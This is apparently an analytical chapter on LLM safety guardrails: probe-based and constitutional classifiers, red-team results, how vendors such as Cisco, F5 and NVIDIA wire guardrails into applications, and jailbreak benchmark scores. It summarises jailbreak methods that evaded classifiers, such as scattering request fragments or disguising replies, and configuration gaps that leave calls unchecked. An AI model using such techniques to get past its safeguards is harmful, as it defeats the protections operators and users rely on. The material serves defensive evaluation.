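As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns each token into a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. A probe is a small classifier trained on these numbers instead of on the text. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

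z = w · a + b

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The number z is called a logit. A logit of 0 means that p is 50 per cent, and higher values mean that harm is more likely.

Probes need very little extra computation because the target model has already computed the activations to write its reply. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

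Google uses probes in Gemini, its language model, to detect misuse. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs performed worse when inputs became much longer. New designs handled longer inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to work across other kinds of traffic. Pairing a probe with a language model prompted to act as a classifier gave the best accuracy with little computation.

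The table compares the designs, using the rule of thumb that a model needs two operations per parameter for each token.

| Design | What it reads | Operations per token | How to change what it blocks |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Pattern rule | Text | Negligible | Edit the rule |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86 million parameters) | Text | 170 million | Retrain |
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | Text | 16 billion | Retrain, or edit its list of categories |
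| gpt-oss-safeguard | Text and a written policy | Varies, plus the reasoning | Edit the policy |
| Linear probe | Target model's activations | 0.4 million | Retrain |

### Setting the threshold

To turn a classifier's scores into decisions, someone has to choose a threshold. The usual method is to decide first how many false alarms are tolerable. For example, a bank that will accept a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent can run the classifier on 10,000 harmless conversations, sort the scores, and put the threshold just below the tenth highest. The bank then tests how many known attacks the classifier catches at that threshold.

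Ten false alarms are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely. A 95 per cent Poisson interval, which allows for chance in counts of rare events, runs from about 4.8 to 18.4. The actual rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.18 per cent, or about 480 to 1,840 false alarms a month on the bank's traffic.

The sample used to set the threshold may also differ from real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic set three systems to flag 0.1 per cent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. (For one system, this setting applied to the second of its two classifiers when used alone.) On Anthropic's own traffic, they refused 0.073, 0.038 and 0.036 per cent of queries. A bank's messages resemble WildChat even less, so a bank should set the threshold on its own conversations.

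### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of how it builds and tests its classifiers, which makes them a useful case to examine. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, set out to block universal jailbreaks that would give a non-expert detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Real examples are scarce, so they generated the training data from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content:

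1. A language model without safety training writes requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any accidental refusals.
3. Software translates and paraphrases the examples and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. An automated red team writes further attacks, including long ones and ones spread over several messages.

The team doesn't have to label the examples by hand because it generates each one to illustrate a known category. To cover a new threat, the team adds a category and generates more data.

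The allowed categories, such as school chemistry, common medicines and household cleaning products, matter as much as the forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues found that classifiers were less robust without the allowed categories. This is probably because a classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a higher threshold to limit false alarms, so it misses more attacks. If the bank built a classifier this way, it would need many examples of customers asking about their own balances as well as other people's.

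The 2025 system uses two classifiers. One checks the prompt before the target model answers. The other checks the reply as the model writes it, estimating after each token whether the full reply will turn out to be harmful. When the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply, though some harmful text can appear first. In a test on about 10,000 jailbreak outputs, the system stopped too late in 1.17 per cent of cases.

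Each of the two classifiers has its own threshold. The team tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that the system could refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more of WildChat's longer conversations than the model did on its own.

The best-known results come from two versions. The first was a prototype that 183 active participants attacked for an estimated 3,000 hours or more, with rewards of up to $15,000 on offer. No single jailbreak got it to answer all ten forbidden questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a normal product.

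The second version covered only chemical weapons and used smaller classifiers. In automated tests, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. On 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports as not statistically significant. An improved version with the broader weapons constitution had a false positive rate of about 1.74 per cent.

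The researchers estimated that the second version added 23.7 per cent to computing costs, based on Anthropic's prices per token and an average conversation of about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. The classifiers process nearly all of the same text as the target model, but at a smaller model's price. The bank's conversations are probably much shorter, so its percentage would differ.

Anthropic then invited the public to attack a chemical-weapons version for a week in February 2025. The 339 participants who passed at least one of eight questions spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people or teams did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The automated grader gave participants much quicker feedback than a real weapons maker would get, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week, though it would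 in normal use.

### Why partial success counts as a win for Anthropic

Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to estimate what their red-teaming results would mean for someone trying to make a weapon. Suppose the process has N steps, all of which have to work. With an unguarded model, they assume that each step succeeds 95 per cent of the time. With the guardrail, the attacker gets full details for 60 per cent of steps and partial details for the rest, which work half the time. The chance of success at each step is therefore

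0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance that every step succeeds falls from about 60 per cent to 7 per cent for 10 steps, and from about 36 per cent to 0.5 per cent for 20. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker can ask again after a failure, so the protection is probably weaker than calculated. Sharma and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration.

This reasoning doesn't apply to the bank, where one successful step is enough to reveal someone's balance. A guardrail that blocks universal jailbreaks but lets through scattered answers may be good enough for questions about weapons and still leak customers' balances every week. The bank needs to know how often any attack succeeds, and tests for universal jailbreaks don't measure this.

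### The 2026 version

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the separate input and output classifiers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a long, harmless-looking text and have the model reassemble them, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless when read without the prompt. These tricks often make the model less capable. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 49 and 32 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues worry that attackers will find versions that weaken the model less.

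Their first change was to use an exchange classifier, which checks the reply together with the prompt. It processes the prompt first, then each batch of new tokens as the target model generates them. They didn't need a new training method because the existing input classifier worked well in this role. Running this larger classifier over every reply made the guardrail about 50 per cent more expensive than the previous generation.

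To bring down the cost, they built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a better one. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything, it can afford many more false alarms. The first-stage classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, which received about 10 per cent of traffic. The cost per exchange, as a share of running the second classifier on everything, was therefore

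1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

The first stage accounts for 77 per cent of the cost, so it was the obvious place to save more. The whole system cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from newer models and more efficient software.

In the final design, a linear probe replaces the first-stage classifier. A basic probe has two problems with text that arrives one token at a time. One is that a single odd token can produce a very high score. During training, the team therefore averages the logits over the latest 16 tokens:

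z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token has a logit of 10 and the other fifteen have logits of −2, the average is −1.25, which gives an estimated probability of harm of about 22 per cent. The token with a logit of 10 would give more than 99.9 per cent on its own. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

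The other problem is that the labels apply to whole exchanges. A harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences, and ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring them as harmless. The team fixed this by weighting the error at each position:

L = Σ wₜ × error(y, z̄ₜ)

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ e^(z̄/τ)

In this softmax-weighted loss, y is the label for the whole exchange, and the sum in the denominator runs over all positions. τ now controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the team set it to 1.

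A harmful exchange with three positions might have averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3, meaning the probe has correctly scored the opening as harmless and the ending as harmful. Measured against the exchange's harmful label, the errors are about 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05. A plain average would give a loss of 2.7 and push the probe to raise its scores for the harmless opening. The softmax weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998, so the weighted loss is only 0.06.

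If the same scores came from a harmless exchange, the last position would have an error of about 3.05 and almost all the weight. The probe would therefore receive a large penalty for one confident false alarm, which is appropriate because a single false alarm in live use is enough to cut off a reply.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe performed nearly as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which needs much more compute. Combining the two worked better than either alone, partly because they tended to make different mistakes. The researchers chose the best weights on the same data they used to report results, which can make the combination look better than it is. But equal weights did almost as well, so the effect was probably small.

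The final system runs the probe on every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, the exchange goes to the Haiku classifier, and the system combines their logits:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

For example, a probe logit of 2 and a classifier logit of −3 give 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. The classifier's doubts outweigh the probe's suspicion, and with a threshold of 0 the reply would continue. (The threshold is made up, as Anthropic has not published the real one.)

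In December 2025, Anthropic tried the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, which normally means a system scores live traffic without affecting what users see. The reported rates, converted to counts per million exchanges, are as follows.

```
1,000,000 exchanges
└── Linear probe checks all of them
    ├── 945,000 continue
    └── 55,000 go to the second stage (5.5%)
        ├── 54,500 continue
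        └── 500 flagged for refusal (0.05% of the total)
```

Fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalates are eventually flagged. A system that refused every escalated exchange would refuse about 110 times as many as one that refused only the flagged ones.

### Checking the reported improvements

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Testing of the previous generation found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final system is the most robust they have tested.

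One event is very little to go on. A 95 per cent Poisson interval shows which underlying rates are compatible with it. At the lower end, the expected number λ is so small that finding even one vulnerability would have a probability of 2.5 per cent. At the upper end, it is so large that finding no more than one would have the same probability:

1 − e^(−λ) = 0.025, so λ = 0.025

e^(−λ)(1 + λ) = 0.025, so λ = 5.57

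Dividing by 198,000 attempts gives a range of 0.1 to 28 vulnerabilities per million. The table shows the same calculation for all four systems, along with the paper's refusal rates and costs.

| System | Vulnerabilities / attempts | Per million attempts (95% interval) | Refusals on real traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Previous generation | 13 / 695,000 | 18.7 (10.0–32.0) | 0.073% | 100 |
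| Exchange classifier | 2 / 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1–32.0) | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 / 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9–20.5) | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 1 / 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1–28.1) | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The interval for the final system overlaps most of the interval for the previous generation, but two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is more informative. If both systems were equally vulnerable, the 14 vulnerabilities would split at least this favourably for the final system about 15 per cent of the time. The results suggest an improvement but are far from establishing one.

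The evidence for the exchange classifier is somewhat stronger, because all three newer systems use one. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the previous generation, a result this favourable would occur by chance between 4 and 5 per cent of the time. This calculation treats the vulnerabilities as independent, so it overstates the evidence if a few skilled people found most of them.

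The tests also changed for the last two systems. Anthropic raised the top reward to $35,000 and gave participants sample questions with the grading criteria, both of which should have helped the attackers. It also replaced half the questions and paid less for attacks that answered only some of them, which may have discouraged people from reporting partial successes. It is hard to know which effect was larger.

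Results for the two-stage cascade differed depending on who tested it. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model. A footnote in the paper reports that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The abstract of *Constitutional Classifiers++* on the conference's website presents this same cascade as the production-grade system and mentions only the bounty result. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert results for the final system, so the finding that it had no universal jailbreaks comes from the kind of test that failed to find them in the cascade.

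Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* reports an 87 per cent drop in refusals, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The 0.38 figure is the increase in refusals measured on 5,000 conversations in 2025. The paper's table gives a rate of 0.073 per cent for the previous generation, which makes the drop about 32 per cent. The final system refuses slightly more often than the exchange classifier or the cascade did.

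The company's summary describes the 0.05 per cent as refusals of harmless queries, while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. This makes little difference for Anthropic, since almost all of its traffic is harmless. It would matter to the bank, where attacks make up 0.1 per cent of requests, because a guardrail that flagged only 0.05 per cent of requests would miss at least half of the attacks.

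The evidence for the savings in compute is much stronger than the evidence for the gains in robustness. The final system uses 3.5 per cent as much compute as the previous generation. The 2025 version added 23.7 per cent to the compute needed to run the model, which suggests that the final system adds about 0.8 per cent, close to Anthropic's estimate of 1 per cent. Anthropic also argues that probes are harder to fool than classifiers that read text. That may be true when attackers know nothing about the probe, but *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) found that a probe on an open-weight model caught fewer attacks when the attacker optimised against it.

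### What an outside vendor can copy

A security vendor could copy much of the method: write a constitution for the bank, generate examples, train an open-weight model as an exchange classifier and put a smaller classifier in front of it. The vendor would need a model that will write the harmful examples, but that is easier to get for bank fraud than for nerve agents. The vendor could also use the bank's own conversations to set the thresholds, which Anthropic doesn't do for its general-purpose classifiers.

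The vendor can't copy the probe if the bank rents a model through an ordinary interface, because the developer returns only text, not activations. Without the probe, the vendor loses the first stage of the final system and 55 per cent of the weight in its final score. The vendor could run a probe on another model that reads the same conversation, but paying for that model to process every token would eliminate most of the savings.

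If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own servers, the vendor could use the model's activations. The vendor would have to train a new probe for each model, and probably again after each fine-tuning. Someone would also have to connect the probe to the software that generates replies and make sure that a flag stops the output. In Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, a bug in this part of the system let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the bug.

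The two-stage cascade is the closest design to Anthropic's final system that an outside vendor can use with a rented model. Anthropic's cascade needed about eight times as much compute as the final system, and it was the one in which outside experts found universal jailbreaks.

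## How guardrails are installed and enforced as a product

A guardrail classifier only produces a score. Other software has to send it the right text, wait for the result and act on it. It also needs instructions for when the classifier is slow or offline. Two companies can buy the same classifier and get very different protection because they connected it differently.

### Where the check sits

Cisco's *AI Defense FAQ* describes three ways to connect an application to its guardrails. A network gateway can intercept the traffic between the application and the model without any change to the application. Engineers can also point the application at a Cisco web address, which checks each message and forwards it, or add calls to Cisco's inspection service to the application's code.

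The inspection service gives the engineers the most control and the most opportunities for mistakes. According to Cisco's *AI Defense Inspection API*, the application sends prompts and replies for evaluation, then decides whether to allow or block them. If a bank's application requested the verdict but didn't act on it, flagged messages would still get through. If the engineers later add a second model call to summarise complaints, it goes unchecked until someone writes the extra code. A call can also be left unchecked on AWS, Amazon's cloud business, because the builder specifies the guardrail in the calls to the model, as described in *Include a guardrail with the Converse API*.

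Cisco concedes that adding checks to every call in a real agent "means touching a lot of code". Its newer Python library therefore alters the model's client software while the program runs, so that calls are inspected automatically. Cisco tells developers to turn on the protection before loading the client software. If they load the client first, the program may run normally with no checks.

A proxy, such as Cisco's web address, covers every call that the application sends through it, but misses calls that take another route, such as those from a developer's script that contacts the model directly. A network gateway could catch the script's calls, but not calls to a model that the bank runs on the same server as the application, because that traffic never crosses the network. Cisco's dashboard shows a connection as "pending" until the first request passes through, so a status of "connected"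 confirms only that some traffic reaches the guardrail.

Cloud providers can also build the check into their own model service. With Google's Model Armor, an administrator can turn on screening for a whole project's use of Gemini models and Google Cloud's own tool connectors, according to Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings*. For other companies' models, the builder can call Model Armor directly, but Google Cloud classes that option as a detector, so the application has to do the blocking. While the built-in screening was in preview, it covered only Gemini replies that arrived all at once.

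### What to do with a flagged message

F5, a networking company, sells a guardrail with three modes, which Red Hat lists as block, audit and redact. Block mode stops the exchange, audit mode lets it continue but flags it for review, and redact mode masks the sensitive part and lets the conversation continue. Redact mode would suit a reply that answers the customer's question but includes a full card number.

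None of these modes leaves the decision to a human. The bank would probably want a person to approve unusual refunds, but having people review every flagged request would take too much staff time. In the earlier example, the guardrail flagged 10,890 requests a month, which would take 363 hours to review at two minutes each.

Before launch, audit mode shows how many harmless requests a rule would have blocked. TrueFoundry, which makes a gateway for language models, recommends starting every rule in audit mode and reviewing a week of records before enforcing it. At the bank, a week of records would cover about 233,000 requests, enough to reveal a rule with too many false alarms.

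Google's *Cisco AI Defense plugin for ADK* describes a plugin that connects Cisco's guardrail to Google's toolkit for building agents. By default, the plugin logs violations and never blocks them. If nobody remembers to change this setting, a bank could see a steady stream of detected attacks on its dashboard and not realise that every one of them had reached the model.

Logs also create a privacy problem. Cisco claims in its FAQ that AI Defense does not capture or store personal data. But it also lists the conversation among the details a logged event typically includes, and says it stores event logs and "other user data" in the United States. When a customer's message contains her account number, the bank should assume the log may contain it too.

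### When the guardrail fails

If the classifier doesn't respond, the application can either continue without it (fail open) or refuse the request (fail closed). Suppose the bank's guardrail is unavailable 0.1 per cent of the time. Failing open would let about 1,000 requests through unchecked each month, of which one, on average, would be an attack. Failing closed would block that attack but also refuse about 999 legitimate requests.

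This calculation favours failing open only if outages are unrelated to attacks. An attacker who can cause a failure can choose which message goes unchecked. NGINX's *Secure LLM traffic with F5 AI Guardrails* covers one such case. NGINX, F5's web-server software, can inspect only prompts that fit in a memory buffer, so it blocks larger ones. A customer who pastes a very long complaint will get an error unless the bank enlarges the buffer. F5 describes the underlying policy format as experimental.

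A classifier may also reply without giving a verdict. MuleSoft, whose gateway can call F5's guardrail, says it treats such a reply as a failure and never as permission to proceed. It says the gateway fails closed by default and returns an error, though customers can change this.

When a classifier check fails, the software that connects the classifier often determines whether content is blocked or allowed, so the same classifier can produce either result. In NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration*, a failed call to Cisco blocks the content by default. A sample configuration in Google's documentation for the Cisco plugin enforces the rules but lets traffic through when the check fails. Galileo's *Securing the Agentic Future*, a blog post from a company that works with Cisco, also includes a sample that allows content on an error. Developers often copy samples, so the bank should disconnect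 the classifier in a test environment and see what the assistant does.

By default, NVIDIA's integration waits up to 30 seconds for Cisco's service to respond. If the service stopped responding and the bank had chosen to fail open, a customer could wait 30 seconds for the input check and another 30 for the output check, then receive an unchecked reply.

The bank can choose differently for different kinds of request. It could fail open for questions about branch opening hours and fail closed for anything that reveals a balance or moves money.

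### Holding or streaming the reply

Chatbots usually stream a reply, showing the words as the model generates them, so an output check must either work on part of the reply or delay it. F5's *Streaming for AI Guardrails* describes the cautious approach of delaying it. When a request passes through F5's platform, F5 collects the full reply, scans it and releases it in one piece, even if the application asked for a stream.

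NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails splits a model's reply into chunks of 200 tokens by default. *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* explains that the software waits for a chunk to fill, shows it to the user and then checks it. If the chunk fails, the stream ends, but the user has already seen it, and it could be around 150 words long. Developers can change one setting to check each chunk before showing it. The software also carries over 50 tokens from the previous chunk, which helps it detect something like an account number split across two chunks.

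The table estimates the delay for one of the bank's replies. The order of the steps comes from the documentation, but the figures are assumptions: the model takes 0.5 seconds to start and writes 400 tokens at 100 tokens a second, and each check takes 0.2 seconds. Every set-up with a guardrail also checks the customer's message first.

| Set-up | First words appear | Reply complete |
|---|---:|---:|
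| No guardrail, streamed | 0.5 s | 4.5 s |
| NeMo, 200-token chunks, show then check | 2.7 s | 4.7 s |
| NeMo, 200-token chunks, check then show | 2.9 s | 4.9 s |
| NeMo, 50-token chunks, check then show | 1.4 s | 4.9 s |
| F5, whole reply held | 4.9 s | 4.9 s |

The 2.7 seconds consist of 0.2 for the input check, 0.5 for the model to start and 2.0 to fill the first chunk. Checking that chunk before showing it adds only another 0.2 seconds. Most of the wait comes from filling the chunk, so the bank could use 50-token chunks, check each one before showing it and still show the first words sooner than NVIDIA's default does. The drawback is that this requires eight output checks instead of two, each based on less text.

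Making chunks smaller eventually slows the reply too. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets a default interval of 50 characters for streamed replies from its agents. At four characters a token, the bank's 400-token reply would need 32 checks. If each took 0.2 seconds and they ran one after another, the checks would take 6.4 seconds, longer than the model takes to write the reply.

A refund takes longer because the model produces a tool call and writes the reply after the tool has run. Checking the tool call and its result would add 0.4 seconds under the same assumptions.

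Streaming can also disable output checks altogether. TrueFoundry's gateway skips output guardrails on streamed replies because the guardrails need the complete text. An engineer who turns on streaming to make the assistant feel faster could remove this protection without changing the guardrail settings.

### Who sets the policy

A large bank may have dozens of applications, and its security team will want some rules to apply to all of them, which is easier with central control. With MuleSoft's integration, the team can change a threshold in F5's console, and the gateway applies it without any change to the application. But a stricter threshold could also start blocking ordinary refund requests, and the assistant's usual release tests wouldn't catch this because they run only when a new version is released. The bank should run its regression tests after policy changes as well as code changes.

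Exceptions can weaken central rules. Google Cloud's Model Armor rejects new rule templates that are less strict than its "floor settings". But a project's own floor settings override those it inherits from the organisation, and an administrator with the right permission can disable the inherited settings entirely. Similarly, an NGINX policy for a single route overrides one for the whole gateway. The security team therefore has to control who can create exceptions.

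The table compares five products. Amazon's product delays streamed text by default, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, and also has an asynchronous mode.

| Product | Where it attaches | Documented responses to a violation | Streamed replies | Where the builder sets policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco AI Defense | Network gateway, proxy, API or library | Log or block | With the API, the application decides | Cisco's console, one policy per connection |
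| F5 AI Guardrails | Proxy, gateway or API | Log, redact or block | Proxy holds the whole reply | F5's console, by project |
| NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails | Library or separate server | Block or mask | Shows each chunk before checking it by default | The application's configuration |
| Google Model Armor | Cloud setting or API | Log or block | Built-in screening excluded them in preview | Organisation, folder or project |
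| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Setting in each model call | Block | Checks chunks before showing them by default | A guardrail specified in the call |

### Checks on tool calls and connectors

A wrong tool call can do more harm than a wrong sentence, for example by moving a bank's money, so the guardrail has to check each call before the tool runs. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to software and data. An MCP server is a connector that provides an agent with a set of tools.

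Guardrail products may treat tool traffic separately from chat. Cisco's plugin for Google's toolkit has separate settings for model calls and MCP calls, and one example in the documentation has enforcement on for model calls and off for MCP calls. With those settings, the bank could filter its customers' messages well but leave the tool calls that issue refunds unchecked.

A hook is code that runs just before or after an agent takes an action. Google's *Hooks* describes hooks that run when an agent executes code or changes files in its sandbox, an isolated workspace. The builder lists the actions that trigger each hook, so any action not listed goes unchecked. The bank's refund function runs outside the sandbox, on the bank's own servers, and would need a separate check there.

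A text classifier is poorly suited to that check because a tool call that refunds £40 to account 12345678 looks the same whether the account belongs to the customer or to someone else. Ordinary code can look up who is logged in, confirm that this person made the original payment, and check that the amount is within the £50 limit. Builders can combine the two approaches. Cisco documents an open-source proxy that can run pattern rules, send text to Cisco's classifier, have a language model judge it, and then apply a written policy to the results.

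Vendors also scan connectors before an agent uses them. Cisco offers free scanners that look for malicious behaviour in MCP servers and for hidden instructions in agent skills, packages that teach an agent to do a task. A scan could stop the bank from installing a connector that secretly copies customer data. But it can't tell whether a legitimate refund tool will later receive the wrong account number, and the owner of a remote connector can change it after the scan. The bank would therefore also need runtime guardrails, which Cisco lists for MCP alongside its scanner.

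### Turning test findings into rules

Vendors present testing and guardrails as a loop in which each new attack improves the defence. F5 (2025) claims customers can turn every red-teaming insight into an active guardrail "with a few clicks". Cisco says its test reports show exactly which guardrails an application needs. Palo Alto Networks' *Remediation Recommendations for AI Red Teaming Risk Assessment* describes a simpler version, in which the software matches each category of risk it finds to an existing setting, such as prompt-injection protection.

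F5 goes further and generates new rules. As F5 describes its AI Remediate product, the process has four steps:

1. The red-teaming tool finds attacks that work, and the software ranks them by priority.
2. The software writes a package of guardrails aimed at those attacks.
3. It tests the package against the original attacks and adjusts it to reduce false alarms.
4. A person approves the package, and F5's guardrail starts to enforce it.

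F5 claims in its marketing that this takes hours instead of weeks. The process could plausibly save time when an attack is already in use and a code change would take a long time.

How far a new rule generalises depends on its type. F5's *Glossary* lists custom guardrails that match keywords, match text patterns or use a language model to apply a written description. Suppose testing finds that the bank's assistant reveals balances to people who claim to be auditors. A keyword rule for "auditor" would stop exact repeats, but it would miss "inspector" and block a real auditor asking about her own mortgage. A written rule against using a claimed job to get someone else's balance should catch more rewordings, including some in other languages. It would still miss an instruction hidden in a receipt if the instruction made no claim about anyone's job.

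The deeper problem is that the assistant can look up other people's balances. If the lookup function returned only the logged-in customer's accounts, these attacks would fail, and so would similar ones the testers never thought of. A guardrail rule can protect the bank while its engineers make that change, but it can also make the change seem less urgent.

F5 (2026) says that the new guardrails are "derived directly from validated attack prompts". Testing them on the original attacks therefore mostly measures whether they recognise the examples they came from. Samvelyan and colleagues' fine-tuned model, for example, resisted saved attacks far better than new ones. F5 also promises repeated tests as models and prompts change. A bank could learn more by setting aside some successful attacks before the software generates the guardrails, and by searching for new attacks with the guardrails switched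 on.

The score that F5 uses can also mislead. AI Remediate rates its packages by F1, which depends heavily on the mix of attacks and harmless prompts in the test. Suppose a new rule flags 48 of 50 attacks and 2 of 50 harmless prompts. Its F1 score is

2 × 48 / (2 × 48 + 2 + 2) = 96 per cent

The first 2 in the brackets' final sum is the number of false alarms, and the other is the number of missed attacks. In the bank's monthly traffic, the same error rates would give 960 correct flags, 39,960 false alarms and 40 missed attacks:

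2 × 960 / (2 × 960 + 39,960 + 40) = 4.6 per cent

A package with an F1 of 96 per cent on a balanced test could make the assistant unusable, so the bank should ask for the false positive rate on its own traffic.

### Who owns the testers

Larger companies have bought several specialist makers of these tools. Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence was an early example. F5 announced in September 2025 that it had completed its purchase of CalypsoAI. Red Hat has confirmed that it bought Chatterbox Labs. Phoronix's *Red Hat Acquires Another AI Company* describes Chatterbox Labs as a private company, founded in 2011, that focused on model testing and guardrails. OpenAI has agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes open-source software for testing language-model applications.

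OpenAI's deal raises the clearest question about independence, because customers may use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with competitors' models. A tester chooses which attacks to run, which judge to use and which results to publicise. Small changes in any of these choices could favour the owner's models without anyone falsifying a result. Customers therefore have a reason to check for such bias, though ownership isn't evidence that it has occurred.

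The same question applies to Red Hat and NVIDIA as to OpenAI. Red Hat belongs to IBM, which develops the Granite language models. Red Hat's testing tool uses Garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, and the stack pairs it with NVIDIA's guardrail software. NVIDIA also develops language models. A buyer could therefore get the test, the guardrail and the model from companies with a stake in how the model scores.

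Model developers can also test their own models better than outsiders can, because they have access to the weights and internal records, such as those OpenAI used to test Atlas. Their tests are useful for finding weaknesses in one model, but less convincing for comparing suppliers.

Open-source software helps because outsiders can read and rerun the attacks. Red Hat plans to open-source Chatterbox Labs' technology over time, according to Phoronix. The owner still decides which changes go into the official version, though others can publish their own versions.

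Cisco and F5 have a different conflict of interest because they sell the remedy for the problems their tests find. A guardrail vendor may test mainly for bad prompts, which a guardrail can block, and less for a refund function that can do more than it should. The bank can reduce this risk by hiring a tester that doesn't sell the guardrail and asking it to attack the whole application, including the refund function.

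## Benchmarks with fixed prompts

A buyer comparing two models or two guardrails has to give both the same test. This is usually a benchmark, a list of prompts written in advance and sent unchanged to every system. Benchmarks are cheap, and anyone with the list can rerun them. A bank shopping for a guardrail will probably see benchmark scores before any other evidence, often without the details it needs to interpret them.

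### Testing a model

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, describe HarmBench as perhaps the most widely adopted benchmark for red teaming. It lists harmful requests that a model should refuse, in areas such as cybercrime and misinformation, but doesn't specify how the attacker must make them. A tester can send each request as written, wrap it in a known jailbreak, or run a search such as TAP on it, and any of these can produce an "ASR on HarmBench". Sending the requests as written mostly measures whether the model refuses when nobody is trying to trick it, while running a search measures only how well the model resists that kind of search with that budget.

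In January 2025, Cisco tested DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from a Chinese start-up, with an automated search for jailbreaks. Researchers from Robust Intelligence and the University of Pennsylvania picked 50 HarmBench requests at random and ran the search algorithm on each. They set the temperature to 0, so the model always picked its most probable next token. Software looked for refusals, and people checked the jailbreaks. Cisco reported that the algorithm succeeded on all 50 requests and that the test cost less than $50 in total.

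The same test covered other models. Capacity, a trade publication, reported rates of 26 per cent for OpenAI's o1 and 36 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Futurism, a technology news site, reported 96 per cent for Meta's Llama 3.1. The table converts these rates to counts and adds 95 per cent binomial intervals to allow for chance in the researchers' draw of 50 requests.

| Model | Requests broken, out of 50 | ASR | 95% interval |
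|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 | 100% | 93–100% |
| Llama 3.1 | 48 | 96% | 86–99.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 36% | 23–51% |
| o1 | 13 | 26% | 15–40% |

Fifty requests were enough to separate the top two models from the bottom two, but not to rank R1 against Llama 3.1, which differed by two requests, or Claude against o1, which differed by five. Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have compromised R1's safety. A single score can't identify a cause, and Llama 3.1's nearly identical result is a reason to doubt that explanation. Cisco also wrote that the research reaffirmed the importance of third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells, but the test included no guardrail, so it couldn't show whether one would have helped. All four models are now obsolete, so the rates are only of historical interest.

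Cisco's 2026 test was much larger. Conley and Chang, who work there, report results for 15 closed models, each given 2,006 single prompts. They also report 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt during a conversation. The table shows seven of the 15 models.

| Model | ASR, single prompts | ASR, multi-turn attacks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
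| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |

With 2,006 prompts, the margin of error on the single-prompt rates is at most about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to show that turning on reasoning made Grok safer on this test. A bank that read the score for one setting and deployed the other would badly misjudge the model's safety.

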